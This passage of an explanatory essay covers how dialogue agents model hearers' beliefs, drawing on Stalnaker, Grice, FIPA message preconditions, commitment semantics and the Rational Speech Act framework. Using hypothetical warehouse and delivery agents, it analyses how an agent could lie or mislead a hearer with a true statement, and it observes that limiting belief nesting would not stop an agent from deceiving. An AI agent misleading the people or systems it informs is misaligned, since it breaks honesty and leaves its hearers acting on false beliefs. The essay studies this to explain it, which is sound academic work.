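# Second-order belief modelling in dialogue agents: how a speaker's model of a hearer's beliefs determines what is asserted

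## Beliefs about beliefs, and what an assertion does

In second-order belief modelling, an agent represents what another agent believes and uses that representation to guide its behaviour. In dialogue, the two agents are a speaker and a hearer, which game theorists call sender and receiver. A dialogue agent is a program that exchanges messages with people or other programs. It can work without representing the hearer's beliefs and simply report whatever information it has stored. Human speakers are often more selective, skipping what the hearer already knows and expecting the hearer to trust them on some subjects and doubt them on others. Developmental psychologists study this capacity in children under the name "theory of mind", and philosophers of language built their accounts of conversation on it. An agent's hearer model is whatever it uses to represent the hearer's beliefs, from a table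 of logged facts to a neural network's prediction.

For example, suppose a warehouse agent runs a loading dock and a delivery agent plans one truck's route. Two roads lead into town, River Road and Hill Road. At nine in the morning, the warehouse agent reads a county notice that River Road is closed. Should it tell the delivery agent?

That depends partly on what the delivery agent believes now. It may have read the same notice, have no view about the road, or be confident that the road is open, in which case a bare statement might need some evidence behind it. It also depends on what the delivery agent will believe after the utterance. "River Road is closed" could leave it with only that belief, or could also lead it to conclude that Hill Road is open, reasoning that the warehouse agent would have mentioned a second closure. Both outcomes assume that the delivery agent thinks the warehouse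 agent is reliable. If last week's road reports were two days old, or if the delivery agent suspects the warehouse of steering trucks towards Hill Road for its own reasons, the message may not change its beliefs.

An agent can get one of these right and the others wrong. For example, a perfect log of what the delivery agent has read does not show how that agent will interpret the next message, or whether the agent will believe it.

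### Counting the levels

B_S means "the speaker believes that", B_H means "the hearer believes that", and p is the proposition that River Road is closed. The order of a belief is the number of nested beliefs, including the speaker's own. So B_S p is first-order, B_S B_H p (the speaker believes that the hearer believes p) is second-order, and B_S B_H B_S p (the speaker believes that the hearer believes that the speaker believes p) is third-order. The speaker's beliefs about what the hearer believes now and what the hearer will believe after the utterance are both second-order.

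The position of the "not" (¬ in symbols) matters as much as the count. B_S ¬B_H p means that the speaker believes the hearer lacks the belief that the road is closed. B_S B_H ¬p means that the speaker believes the hearer thinks the road is open. ¬B_S B_H p is much weaker than either, since it is true even of a speaker that has never considered the hearer. An agent that treats this last condition as if it were the first will assert p even when it has no idea whether the hearer already believes it. A formal rule for when one agent should inform another must specify which of these conditions it uses.

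Researchers differ in how they number orders of belief. Developmental psychologists start from zero. *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind* (Arslan, Hohenberger and Verbrugge, 2017) gives the example of David, who thinks that there is a newspaper on the table (zero-order), that Jessica knows there is (first-order), and that Jack believes that Jessica knows it (second-order). Because this system doesn't count David's own belief, its numbers are one lower than in a system that does.

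| What the warehouse agent thinks | In symbols | Order, counting every belief | Order in developmental psychology |
|---|---|---|---|
| River Road is closed | B_S p | first | zero |
| The delivery agent believes it is closed | B_S B_H p | second | first |
| The delivery agent believes that the warehouse agent believes it is closed | B_S B_H B_S p | third | second |

Psychologists test for this extra level with a standard "second-order" task. In the version used in *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, Ayla moves a chocolate from a drawer to a toy box. Murat sees her through the window, but Ayla does not notice him. The child is then asked where Ayla thinks Murat will look for the chocolate. The right answer is the drawer. A child who answers "toy box" has given the chocolate's real location, which is also where Murat would look. To answer correctly, the child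 must form a belief about Ayla's belief about Murat's belief. According to Arslan and colleagues, children can do this between the ages of five and seven, and can do the task with one level fewer at around four.

The confusion is harder to spot in AI research, because the stated order is often that of a story character's belief. In *ToMATO* (2025), a benchmark for language models, what A thinks is first-order and what B thinks that A thinks is second-order. The instructions for extracting beliefs in *OmniToM* (2026) likewise assign order 0 to facts about the world, order 1 to a character's beliefs about those facts, and order 2 to beliefs about other characters' beliefs. As descriptions of the characters, these labels match the count in the table's third column. But the system taking the test is outside the story and needs a belief about A's belief to answer a "first-order" question about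 A, so the order of its own belief is one higher than the published number.

Even the corrected number can overstate how much nested reasoning a question requires. In *Beyond Belief Nesting*, You, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a question may name four people's beliefs when a single event settles them all. If the warehouse agent and the delivery agent read the nine o'clock notice together on a shared screen, that event settles what each believes, what each believes the other believes, and so on. If the warehouse agent alone then learns at ten that the road has reopened, its belief about the road dates from ten, but its belief about the delivery agent's belief still dates from nine. They therefore define a question's "effective order" as the number of distinct events that settle its successive layers of belief. They audited the 120 hardest questions in Hi-ToM, an older benchmark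 whose questions nest up to four beliefs, and found that only 2.5% needed four distinct events. On new questions they wrote so that every layer had its own event, four frontier models without special prompting averaged 73.5% when the question named one belief and 44.6% when it named two. These are second- and third-order questions if the model's own belief is counted, so mislabelling the order by one can hide a large difference in difficulty.

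### Common ground, and what an assertion adds to it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion (2021) defines asserting something as claiming that it is the case. This definition leaves open what the claim does to a conversation. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker's answer, which much later work builds on, relies on the notion of common ground, which is what the parties to a conversation take for granted and take each other to take for granted.

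The opening example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) shows why that definition needs its second half. Betty is coming to town tomorrow. If she emails Fred and Barney the news separately, both men know that she is coming, but neither knows that the other knows. If she tells them both in one email, her visit is common ground between them. In the simplest version of the idea, which Stalnaker (2002) uses as his starting point in *Common Ground*, p is common ground in a group when everyone believes p, everyone believes that everyone believes p, and so on without end.

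One can picture common ground as the set of possibilities compatible with what the parties jointly take for granted. If each of two roads may be open or closed, there are four possibilities: both open, only River Road closed, only Hill Road closed, and both closed. Stalnaker's *Assertion Revisited* describes an assertion as a proposal to exclude the possibilities in which what the speaker asserts is false. A speaker who asserts "River Road is closed" proposes to exclude the two possibilities in which River Road is open. If C is the set before the utterance and [p] is the set of possibilities in which p is true, an accepted assertion of p leaves C ∩ [p], their overlap.

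An assertion is only a proposal to reduce the context set C, since the hearer can refuse it. In his 1978 paper, quoted at length in Sider's *Stalnaker on Assertion*, Stalnaker makes the reduction conditional on there being "no objections from the other participants". He also requires an asserted proposition to be true in some of the possibilities in C and false in others, because asserting what is already common ground would remove no possibilities and asserting what the common ground excludes would remove them all.

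This rule tests the warehouse agent's message against the common ground, not against the delivery agent's beliefs. Suppose the delivery agent has read the notice privately. The closure is still not common ground, so the assertion passes. It gives the delivery agent no new information about the road, but it changes the agents' beliefs about each other's beliefs. Each can now count on the other knowing about the closure, so the warehouse agent can load the truck for the longer route without checking first.

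A dialogue agent cannot look up the common ground, because it depends on what both participants believe. The agent has only its own belief about the common ground, which Stalnaker calls the speaker's presupposition and writes B_a C, "a believes that it is common belief that". Two speakers' presuppositions can differ, but only if at least one of them has a false belief, and Stalnaker observes that everyone in the conversation can fail to notice the mismatch.

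The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on common ground is sceptical that anyone holds the endless series of beliefs in the definition. A finite mind can easily write down "everyone believes this at every level" without having infinitely many distinct beliefs, and the arguments that people have them mostly show only that people would be entitled to them. Bach and Harnish, whose definition the entry discusses, stop at three levels. David Lewis defined the series in terms of reasons to believe, which can go on forever without anybody drawing the conclusions. Actual agents draw the first few and stop when their resources run out. Other theorists build common ground from commitments between the parties and leave beliefs out of its definition. The bounded versions are the natural ones for an engineer, and three levels are enough to state everything that follows here.

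The parties also need not believe everything in the common ground. Stalnaker's final definition replaces "believe" with "accept for the purpose of the conversation" at the bottom level, so two people can reason from an assumption both think false. The levels above remain beliefs because a speaker needs a working model of the hearer to deceive as well as to inform. Stalnaker notes that even a liar has to believe that the information needed to interpret the lie really will be common ground.

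### Quality, quantity and the hearer

Stalnaker traces the term "common ground" to Paul Grice, whose 1967 lectures also gave the best-known account of what hearers expect from speakers. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) treats conversation as cooperative and derives a set of maxims from this. The maxims of Quality are "Do not say what you believe to be false" and "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence". Under the maxims of Quantity, a speaker should be as informative as the current purposes of the exchange require, and no more.

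The warehouse agent can check Quality alone, by comparing the sentence with its own beliefs and its evidence for them. Quantity also involves the hearer's beliefs. Grice compares it to helping someone mend a car. If I need four screws, I expect you to hand me four, not two or six. But how many I need depends on how many I already have. In the same way, how much information a hearer requires depends on what the hearer already believes, so a speaker who tries to follow Quantity has to guess at those beliefs. Grice does not put the point in terms of nested beliefs, but it follows from his wording. Stalnaker comes close to stating it when he remarks that if one man has reason to tell another something, he must think that the other doesn't know it already.

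Grice was unsure whether the second Quantity maxim was needed, since saying too much might only waste time. But he also recognised that a hearer might look for a point in the extra information and be misled. The road case supports this concern, because a delivery agent that already knows about the nine o'clock closure and receives a true message about it at eleven may reasonably but wrongly infer that something new has happened.

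Saying too little has the same effect. A hearer who assumes that the speaker is following the maxim of Quantity will take silence about Hill Road as a sign that it is open. "River Road is closed" is literally consistent with Hill Road being open or closed, but the hearer's expectations rule out the second possibility. Any prediction of what the hearer will believe must therefore include what the hearer will infer from the speaker's choice to say no more.

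The maxims can also clash. If someone asks the warehouse agent how long the closure will last, the agent may lack adequate evidence for an informative answer. Grice also describes a speaker who openly opts out ("my lips are sealed") and one who quietly violates a maxim and will in some cases be liable to mislead.

### Sincerity and competence

Whether the delivery agent will accept the message depends on the speaker's sincerity and competence, which the word "reliable" combines. A speaker is sincere if it says only what it believes, and competent if its beliefs match the facts. Stalnaker's example requires both. Alice tells Bob, who didn't know she has a sister, that she can't come to the meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob may reject the excuse because the sister can take a bus, but the sister's existence still becomes shared information. Stalnaker's explanation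 is that Alice and Bob already take it for granted that Alice knows whether she has a sister and is being honest. If either assumption were missing, Bob would have no reason to believe she has a sister.

In symbols, sincerity about the road is the conditional "if S says p, then B_S p", and competence is "if B_S p, then p". Chained together they take the hearer from the utterance to the fact. Now consider what the warehouse agent has to believe in order to predict that its word will carry:

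B_S B_H (if S says p, then B_S p)

A speaker's belief about its own perceived sincerity is third-order because it nests three beliefs: the speaker believes that the hearer believes that the speaker says only what it believes. The same goes for perceived competence, since competence is also a property of the speaker's beliefs. Arslan and colleagues cite this level, which they call second-order, for keeping up a lie, where a child has to reason about what the listener knows about what the liar knows.

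The delivery agent could represent trust more simply, by keeping only a tally of how often the warehouse agent's road reports turned out to be true. It then believes "if S says p, then p", which doesn't mention what the speaker believes, so the warehouse agent's belief about that tally is only second-order. However, a tally cannot distinguish a speaker who lies from one who reads old notices, and the two problems need different remedies. If the delivery agent doubts only the warehouse agent's competence, the warehouse agent may well resolve the doubt by quoting the date and source of the notice. If the delivery agent doubts the warehouse agent's sincerity, further details from that agent are worth little, and the delivery agent will want to see the notice itself.

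The same distinctions separate the ways an utterance can leave a hearer with a false belief, though deceptive speech can be divided more finely. The warehouse agent lies if it says that River Road is closed while believing it open, in order to make the delivery agent believe it is closed. It misleads with a truth if it says that trucks used River Road at eight this morning, which they did, expecting the delivery agent to conclude wrongly that the road is still open. It makes an honest error if it sincerely reports a closure that the county has since lifted. A speaker that obeys the maxims of Quality never lies, and it makes fewer honest errors because it checks its evidence, but it can still mislead with a truth. The fault in that case is an omission, which can be detected only by predicting what the hearer will believe.

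## Logical rules for when an agent should inform another

A speaker needs a rule for deciding whether to speak, based on its beliefs about the hearer. One early source of such rules was planning, the branch of AI in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that will achieve a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which hold afterwards. *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts* (Cohen and Perrault, 1979) applied this scheme to speech acts, the philosophers' term for things people do by speaking, such as requesting and informing. In this account, a speech act mainly changes what the speaker and hearer believe about each other.

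### Informing as a step in a plan

Suppose the warehouse agent wants the delivery agent to believe that River Road is closed, and plans backwards from that goal. The operator (a planner's description of an action) with this effect is CONVINCE. Its precondition is that the hearer believes that the speaker believes the proposition, B_H B_S p. Another operator, INFORM, has exactly that as its effect, and its own precondition is B_S p: the speaker has to believe what it says. The warehouse agent has read the county notice, so the precondition holds and the plan is complete. (INFORM also requires that the speaker want to perform it, which is trivially true of a step in the speaker's own plan.)

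Because INFORM and CONVINCE are separate operators, a speaker can succeed in informing a hearer who refuses to believe what is said. INFORM depends on the speaker's perceived sincerity and CONVINCE on the speaker's perceived competence, which are the two parts of reliability. Cohen and Perrault knew that CONVINCE made persuasion far too easy, since it lets a speaker convince anyone who thinks the speaker believes the proposition. In a footnote they describe a bizarre result in which a speaker lies, the hearer acknowledges being convinced, and the speaker can then come to believe its own lie because the hearer believes it.

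INFORM has no precondition about what the hearer already believes, whereas REQUEST requires the speaker to believe that the hearer can perform the action and that the hearer believes so too. Instead, a general principle of planning rules out redundant INFORMs. A planner should never add an action whose effects it believes are already true or will be. A warehouse agent that believes the delivery agent knows about River Road therefore has no goal left to pursue and does not plan an INFORM. The same principle stops a planner from asking John to leave the room when it believes that he already wants to. But the principle draws only on beliefs the planner has, so a planner with no idea what its hearer believes will still speak.

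Cohen and Perrault also wanted a hearer model to hold partial information. A traveller can believe that a clerk knows which gate the train leaves from without knowing the gate herself, and this belief gives her a reason to ask the clerk.

### Inform, confirm and disconfirm

By 2000, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, had used the same scheme in a proposed industry standard for software agents. The preliminary text of its message library (FIPA, 2000) gave each type of message "feasibility preconditions" and a "rational effect", the result the speaker wants. The preconditions for informing included conditions on the hearer's beliefs.

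The speaker is i, the hearer is j, and φ stands for any proposition. B_i φ means that i believes φ. U_i φ means that i is uncertain about φ but thinks it more likely than not. An agent that gives φ exactly even odds is not "uncertain" in this sense, though it would be in the everyday sense. No agent can both believe φ and be uncertain about it. Bif_j φ is short for "j either believes φ or believes ¬φ", and Uif_j φ is short for "j leans one way or the other". The signs ∧ and ∨ mean "and" and "or".

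| Act | Preconditions | Effect the speaker is after |
|---|---|---|
| inform φ | B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i(Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ) | B_j φ |
| confirm φ | B_i φ ∧ B_i U_j φ | B_j φ |
| disconfirm φ | B_i ¬φ ∧ B_i(U_j φ ∨ B_j φ) | B_j ¬φ |

Each precondition requires sincerity, meaning that the speaker believes φ or, for disconfirm, believes that φ is false. To confirm φ, the speaker must also believe that the hearer leans towards φ without being sure. To disconfirm φ, it must believe that the hearer either believes φ or leans towards it. To inform hearer j of φ, speaker i must not already believe that j has a view on φ, which is written ¬B_i(Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ). Bif_j φ means that j has a firm view on φ, in either direction, and Uif_j φ means that j has a tentative one.

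In FIPA's example for disconfirm, agent i believes that sharks are not mammals and that agent j thinks they are, and i tries to change j's mind. We can vary this example by changing only what i believes about j.

| What i believes about j | Act open to i |
|---|---|
| j believes that a shark is a mammal | disconfirm "a shark is a mammal" |
| j thinks that it probably is | disconfirm "a shark is a mammal" |
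| j thinks that it probably is not | confirm "a shark is not a mammal" |
| j believes that it is not | none |
| j has no view | inform "a shark is not a mammal" |
| i has no idea what j thinks | inform "a shark is not a mammal" |

The last two rows allow the same act although i knows much more about j in one than in the other. This is because the "not" is placed so that inform requires only that the speaker lack a belief about the hearer. According to the standard, "The sender is not required to establish whether the receiver knows p." The rationale is that an agent cannot rationally intend to bring about what it knows is already the case, but it can if it doesn't know. An agent must either believe that its act is feasible or intend to reach that belief, but this does not require it to ask the hearer. Agents in this logic are always right about their own beliefs, so a speaker that knows nothing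 about its hearer can check the condition by examining its own beliefs.

The rule also leaves a gap when one agent believes that another has a view but does not know which. Suppose the warehouse agent sees in a log that the delivery agent opened a road report this morning, but cannot see which edition. It concludes that the delivery agent has a definite belief about whether River Road is open. The warehouse agent cannot inform the delivery agent of the closure, because it believes that the delivery agent already has a view. It cannot confirm the closure, because it does not believe that the delivery agent merely leans towards thinking the road is closed. It cannot disconfirm "the road is open", because it does not believe that the delivery agent thinks so. The warehouse agent must ask the delivery agent what it believes before it can use any of the three acts, even though the delivery agent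 may be about to set off for a closed road.

The gap arises because FIPA shaped the preconditions so that no two of these acts would fit the same situation. An annex gives a fuller, "theoretical" version of inform that has no such gap, because as far as the hearer's attitude to φ is concerned, it forbids the act only when the speaker believes that the hearer already believes φ. It also forbids the act when the speaker believes that the hearer believes that the speaker does not believe φ. This third-order condition, which the version meant for use omits, comes close to perceived sincerity, since there is little point in telling φ to someone who is convinced that you don't believe it.

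Inform is stricter than Stalnaker's test for assertion in one respect. If the warehouse agent knows that the delivery agent has privately read about a closure, Stalnaker's test still lets the warehouse agent mention the closure, but inform does not. The warehouse agent would have to say something else, such as "I know about the closure too".

A hearer can also learn from the speaker's choice of act, because in this logic a hearer who observes an act may conclude that its lasting preconditions hold. From a disconfirm, j can infer that i thinks sharks are not mammals, and that i thought j believed, or leaned towards believing, that they are. If j already knew that sharks are not mammals, j learns that i's model of j's beliefs is wrong and can correct i.

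Under FIPA's definitions, the hearer j may conclude from the message that the speaker believes φ and wants j to believe it. Whether j then believes φ depends on "the receiver's trust in the sincerity and reliability of the sender". The standard has no formula for this trust, though later models express it as a probability.

An agent that obeys the FIPA standard cannot lie by informing, because the sincerity condition requires it to believe what it says. The condition also applies to relayed messages. If the warehouse agent asks a dispatcher to inform the driver of something, the dispatcher must believe it too. Otherwise, the dispatcher can only report that the warehouse agent wants the driver informed. FIPA compares the remaining preconditions to Grice's maxims of quantity and relation (relevance), but they cover only part of what Grice meant. For example, a warehouse agent may tell the delivery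 agent that trucks used River Road at eight if it believes this and has no idea whether the delivery agent has heard. The preconditions allow this even though the delivery agent will draw a false conclusion from it. Despite this gap, BEDA, a recent dialogue system, still uses similar conditions.

### Announcements that make themselves false

All these preconditions describe the hearer before the message arrives. A speaker also needs to know what the hearer will believe afterwards, and adding the message's content to the hearer's old beliefs does not always give the right result. Suppose the warehouse agent truthfully announces, "River Road is closed, and you do not know that it is." Once the delivery agent hears and believes this, it knows that the road is closed, which makes the second half of the sentence false and therefore the whole sentence false.

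Dynamic epistemic logic, which studies how messages change what agents know, makes this precise. A truthful public announcement removes every possibility in which the announced sentence was false, and everyone involved can see that everyone else has removed it. In a simple example, the hearer cannot tell whether the road is closed (p) or open (¬p), so there are two possibilities. The speaker announces p ∧ ¬K_H p, where K_H p means "the hearer knows p". This sentence is true in the first possibility, since the road is closed and the hearer cannot tell, and false in the second, since the road is open. The announcement therefore removes the second possibility. Only the first remains, so the hearer now knows that the road is closed, and p ∧ ¬K_H p is false.

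The result holds for any number of possibilities. The sentence p ∧ ¬K_H p is false wherever p is false, so announcing it removes every possibility in which p is false. If [φ]ψ means "after a truthful announcement of φ, ψ holds", then [p ∧ ¬K_H p] K_H p is true in every such model.

The preconditions for inform do not screen out such a sentence. Suppose the warehouse agent believes that the road is closed and that the delivery agent has no view about it. It then meets every precondition for informing the delivery agent that p ∧ ¬B_j p, where belief has replaced knowledge. The effect it is after is B_j(p ∧ ¬B_j p), a state that no agent in FIPA's logic can be in:

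1. If j believed the whole sentence, it would believe p.
2. Agents in this logic know their own beliefs, so j would also believe that it believes p.
3. The second half of the sentence has j believing that it does not believe p, and the logic rules out contradictory beliefs.

A speaker that worked this out would drop the plan. The preconditions alone would let it go ahead.

Few agents will ever send that sentence, but an outdated record can cause the same problem. Suppose the warehouse agent stores the note "the delivery agent does not know about River Road" and sends its message because of it. The note becomes false once the delivery agent learns of the closure from the message. If the warehouse agent doesn't then update the note, it will keep announcing the closure.

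Public announcements are an idealisation too, because everybody hears them, believes them and sees that the others do. They remove only the possibilities that their literal content excludes, so the calculation does not include the delivery agent's conclusion that Hill Road must be open.

### Private beliefs and public commitments

In an open system, where different firms build agents that serve different interests, nobody outside a firm can see what its agent believes, so outsiders cannot check whether the agent is following these rules. The computer scientist Munindar Singh made this his central objection to definitions like those for inform. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh (1999) argued that even access to the code would not be enough, because existing theories of belief do not assign one definite set of beliefs to a given program. FIPA had conceded much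 of this. It requires agents that claim to conform to behave as the formal definitions specify, but it describes testing for conformance as an unsolved problem.

Singh proposed to define messages by the commitments they create. In an auction, a raised hand counts as a bid whatever the bidder privately intended. In the same way, an agent x that informs y of p takes on three commitments, which follow the three claims that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas found implicit in every communication:

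- x is committed to y that p is true.
- x is committed to y that x believes p.
- x is committed to the group in which both agents take part that its informing y of p guarantees p, which amounts to having reason to know it.

An observer can record these commitments and compare them with events. If River Road turns out to be open, the warehouse agent has broken the first commitment, and the observer can tell without examining its beliefs. The second commitment is harder to check. Contradictory statements may expose an insincere agent, but Singh accepts that nobody can check this commitment reliably in open systems.

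The gain in verifiability therefore has drawbacks. A lie about the road and an honest error both break the first commitment. Only the lie breaks the second, which nobody can reliably check. A misleading truth is a worse problem because it breaks none of the three. Trucks did use River Road at eight, the warehouse agent believes that they did, and it had good reason to.

Much of the field nevertheless came to favour the commitment approach. In *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2013), nine researchers agreed that the meaning of messages in open systems must rest on social concepts and that FIPA's semantics does not suit such systems, but they disagreed about how much this settles. Jamal Bentahar, one of the nine, wrote that researchers had yet to deal adequately with how and what to communicate. Many had specified protocols, but few had asked how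 an agent should decide which move to make and what information to reveal. He suggested looking to game theory, learning and Bayesian methods. Another, Frank Dignum, complained that commitment semantics only moves the problem, since the link between an agent's commitments and its behaviour is itself poorly defined.

Even public commitments depend on what each party has observed. In an example from Chopra and colleagues, messages between a customer and a merchant cross in transit. The customer infers that the merchant is committed to deliver the goods, while the merchant infers that it isn't. Each has only a local record, and there is no global one to consult. Amit Chopra had worked out rules for commitments that avoid such mismatches, but the example shows that defining a commitment in social terms does not by itself make it common ground.

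Singh's objection counts against belief conditions in a standard that outsiders have to enforce, but not against hearer models in general. An agent can apply such conditions to itself without inspecting anyone's code, because it consults only its own hearer model. Singh leaves room for this by assigning Grice's maxims to pragmatics, the part of meaning that varies with the application, rather than to the fixed definition of each message.

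### What a current protocol specifies

Agent2Agent is an open standard for messages between independently built agents. Version 0.2.1 of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes the goal of letting agents exchange information without access to each other's internal state. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification (Release Candidate v1.0)* calls this principle "opaque execution".

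An account from the Agentic AI Foundation describes the standard in terms of four objects. An agent card describes who an agent is, what it can do and how to reach it. A task is a unit of work with a state and a history. A message consists of text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data, and an artifact is the output of a task. The operations in the release candidate send messages, fetch or cancel tasks, and retrieve agent cards.

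These lists contain no equivalent of inform, confirm or disconfirm, no condition on what the receiver believes, and no commitments of Singh's kind. A task's history records part of what the agents have exchanged, so it could help a speaker build a hearer model, but whether the warehouse agent mentions River Road depends on the program that runs it.

### How many levels an agent needs

The designer of a dialogue agent has to decide how deeply to nest its beliefs about beliefs. Cohen and Perrault counted two levels for representing a disagreement, three for a successful lie and four for believing that someone has lied to you, and they saw no upper limit. Taylor and Carletta argued in *Limiting nested beliefs in cooperative dialogue* (1994) that cooperative agents can stop at three. Such an agent represents its first-, second- and third-order beliefs separately, and uses its third-order beliefs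 to represent all deeper ones too.

The evidence came from simulating the Map Task, an experiment in which two people have maps of the same terrain that differ in some landmarks. One map shows a route, and its owner, the guide, has to describe the route to the other person, the follower. Most of the simulated exchanges needed little nesting of beliefs. For example, if the follower did not understand a description that mentioned a swamp, it could recognise what the guide was trying to achieve and ask where the swamp was.

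The third level mattered after a repair. Once the guide had explained that the swamp was left of the waterfall, the follower could place the first section of the route but did not believe the guide knew it could. To plan the helpful remark that it had finished with that section, the follower had to distinguish what it knew from what the guide believed it knew.

Taylor and Carletta argue that cooperative speakers don't need more than three levels of nested belief, because they can resolve deeper confusion by talking about the subject itself. A follower who worries that the guide doubts whether she has found the palm beach can just say that she has found it. Their hardest case involves Ann, who works at Ford and knows about a secret prototype of the Escort, a car model. Bob, an industrial spy, has found out about the prototype and Ann's involvement, but he doesn't know that Ann watched his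 break-in on a hidden camera. With only three levels, Ann can't call either car just "the new Escort", and if Bob uses the phrase, she has to ask which car he means. This is plausible if they are cooperating, since asking takes less effort than the deeper reasoning. But if they are rivals, the question would reveal what Ann knows, so she needs the deeper levels.

The argument is persuasive for the kind of conversation it covers, but it rests on a simulation and an analysis of examples. The paper notes that the Map Task recordings contain few wrongly resolved references, which are the cases most likely to need deep nesting. The simulation also treats every utterance as mutually believed as soon as it occurs. Software agents whose messages cross in transit, like the customer and the merchant, cannot rely on this.

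Deception needs the extra levels only when it involves secrecy between parties who may be watching each other, as Ann and Bob are. Cohen and Perrault count three levels for an ordinary lie, and the restricted model already has three. Taylor and Carletta describe a physics teacher who presents Newton's mechanics while knowing about relativity, and their model handles this without extra depth. Misleading a hearer with a true statement takes only a second-order belief about what the hearer will conclude. Limiting an agent to shallow nesting would therefore not prevent it from deceiving.

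## Probabilistic models that choose words by predicting the hearer's new belief

FIPA's preconditions determine whether a speaker may inform a hearer of something, but two true sentences can both meet them even when one would help the hearer far more. To choose between them, the speaker has to estimate how strongly the hearer believes each possibility and predict how each sentence would change those beliefs. The Rational Speech Act (RSA) framework does this with probabilities. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) presented its basic version, in which speakers choose words based on how a hearer would interpret them, and hearers interpret words based on how a speaker would choose them.

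### Three layers of reasoning

Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, write the model as three equations, each building on the one before. The bottom layer is the "literal listener", L₀, a hearer who considers only what the words mean:

L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) × ⟦u⟧(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, u is an utterance, and P(s) is the probability the hearer gave s before hearing u. ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if u is true in s and 0 if it is false. ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results need rescaling to add up to one. The hearer rules out every state in which u is false and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. This is close to Stalnaker's account of assertion, but it updates one hearer's degrees of belief instead of the common ground.

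The speaker, S₁, knows the true state and predicts how this hearer will react:

S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(s | u) − C(u)])

The part in square brackets is the utterance's utility. It rises with the hearer's predicted belief in the true state and falls with the penalty C(u), which might reflect the length of the sentence. The exponential turns utilities into probabilities of choosing each utterance, a step known as a softmax. The parameter α sets how consistently the speaker chooses the utterance with the highest utility. When α is near zero, the speaker chooses almost at random among true utterances, and as α grows, the speaker settles on the best one.

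At the top is the "pragmatic listener", L₁, who works backwards from the words to the state that would have led the speaker to choose them:

L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S₁(u | s)

### A worked example

Suppose a conveyor has stopped because exactly one of its three parts, A, B or C, has failed. A maintenance agent knows that A failed. Its status channel carries only one test result at a time, and only for parts that passed, so it can tell the repair agent either "not B" or "not C". Both are true, and the better choice depends on what the repair agent already suspects.

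| Repair agent's beliefs in A, B, C | Belief in A after "not C" | Belief in A after "not B" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Suppose a repair agent believes the fault is in A with probability 0.2, B with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.6. It gains most from hearing that C is fine, because "not C" raises the probabilities of A and B to 0.5 each. "Not B" raises the probability of A only to 0.25.

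If the cost term is zero for both sentences, the speaker's rule reduces to raising each of these numbers to the power α and normalising. For the repair agent in the table's top row, with α = 1, the speaker says "not C" with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3. At α = 4, the odds for "not C" rise from 2:1 to 16:1, and the speaker says it about 94% of the time.

These figures assume that the speaker knows which hearer it faces. If it is only 80% sure that the repair agent mainly suspects C, it can average the logarithms over the two possible hearers:

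- "not C": 0.8 × log 0.5 + 0.2 × log 0.25 = −0.83
- "not B": 0.8 × log 0.25 + 0.2 × log 0.5 = −1.25

With these utilities and α = 1, the speaker says "not C" about 60% of the time, down from 67%. A speaker that thinks both hearers are equally likely chooses either utterance with equal probability. Each gain in knowledge about the hearer shifts the speaker's choice of words, which is not the case under FIPA's condition for informing.

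The cost term can also make the speaker keep quiet. Silence leaves the repair agent's probability that A failed at 0.2, which has a utility of log 0.2, or −1.61. If the cost is 0.3 for each sentence and zero for silence, "not C" beats silence at −0.99, but "not B" falls just below it at −1.69. If the repair agent were already 99% sure that A had failed, no sentence could improve the utility by more than about 0.01, so any cost above that would favour silence. This resembles the planners' rule against redundant informing, except that redundancy is now a matter of degree.

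The example changes if the repair agent is a pragmatic listener, which reasons about how the speaker chooses its words. Here, the speaker can also say "not A" when another part has failed, α = 1, and utterances have no costs. Suppose the maintenance agent wrongly thinks that the repair agent mainly suspects B, and so says "not B", when the repair agent mainly suspects C. The repair agent reasons that a speaker who knew A had failed would say "not B" one time in three, while a speaker who knew C had failed would say it half the time. Its belief in A therefore falls from 0.2 to 0.18, and its belief in C rises from 0.6 to 0.82. The maintenance agent has unintentionally misled its hearer with a true sentence because its model of the hearer was wrong.

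The literal listener's equation predicts a rise to 0.25, so a speaker relying on it would not foresee the drop. To foresee it, the speaker would have to represent L₁, which requires four nested beliefs: the speaker's belief about the hearer's belief about the speaker's belief about a literal hearer's belief. That is one level more than Taylor and Carletta thought cooperative agents need.

### How well the equations fit people's choices

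Frank and Goodman tested the model with sets of three simple objects. One such set contains a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker who wants to pick out the blue circle can say "blue", which fits two objects, or "circle", which fits one. At α = 1, the model's speaker says "circle" two-thirds of the time. A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" therefore assigns a probability of 0.6 to the blue square, because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

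One group bet on which word a speaker would use, and another bet on which object a speaker meant. A third group bet on the meaning of an unknown word, which measured how likely people were to refer to each object in the first place. Frank and Goodman used bets from 745 people. The average bets correlated with the model's predictions at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for hearers.

The fit is impressive partly because the experimenters fixed α at 1 and gave every word the same cost, which left them little room to tune the model. But some predictions were 100, because the word fit only that object, or 0, because the word did not fit it, and almost any sensible model would get those right. Without them, the correlation for hearers was 0.87. The task also gave people a ready-made list of objects and words, which ordinary conversation does not.

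### Truth as a by-product of accuracy

Nothing in the speaker's equation mentions honesty, yet this speaker never says anything it knows to be false. A false sentence would make a literal listener strike out the true state. The hearer's belief in it would be zero, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, no other advantage could compensate. Scontras and colleagues make the connection to Grice explicit by splitting the equation into factors. With a hearer who starts out thinking all states equally likely, it becomes:

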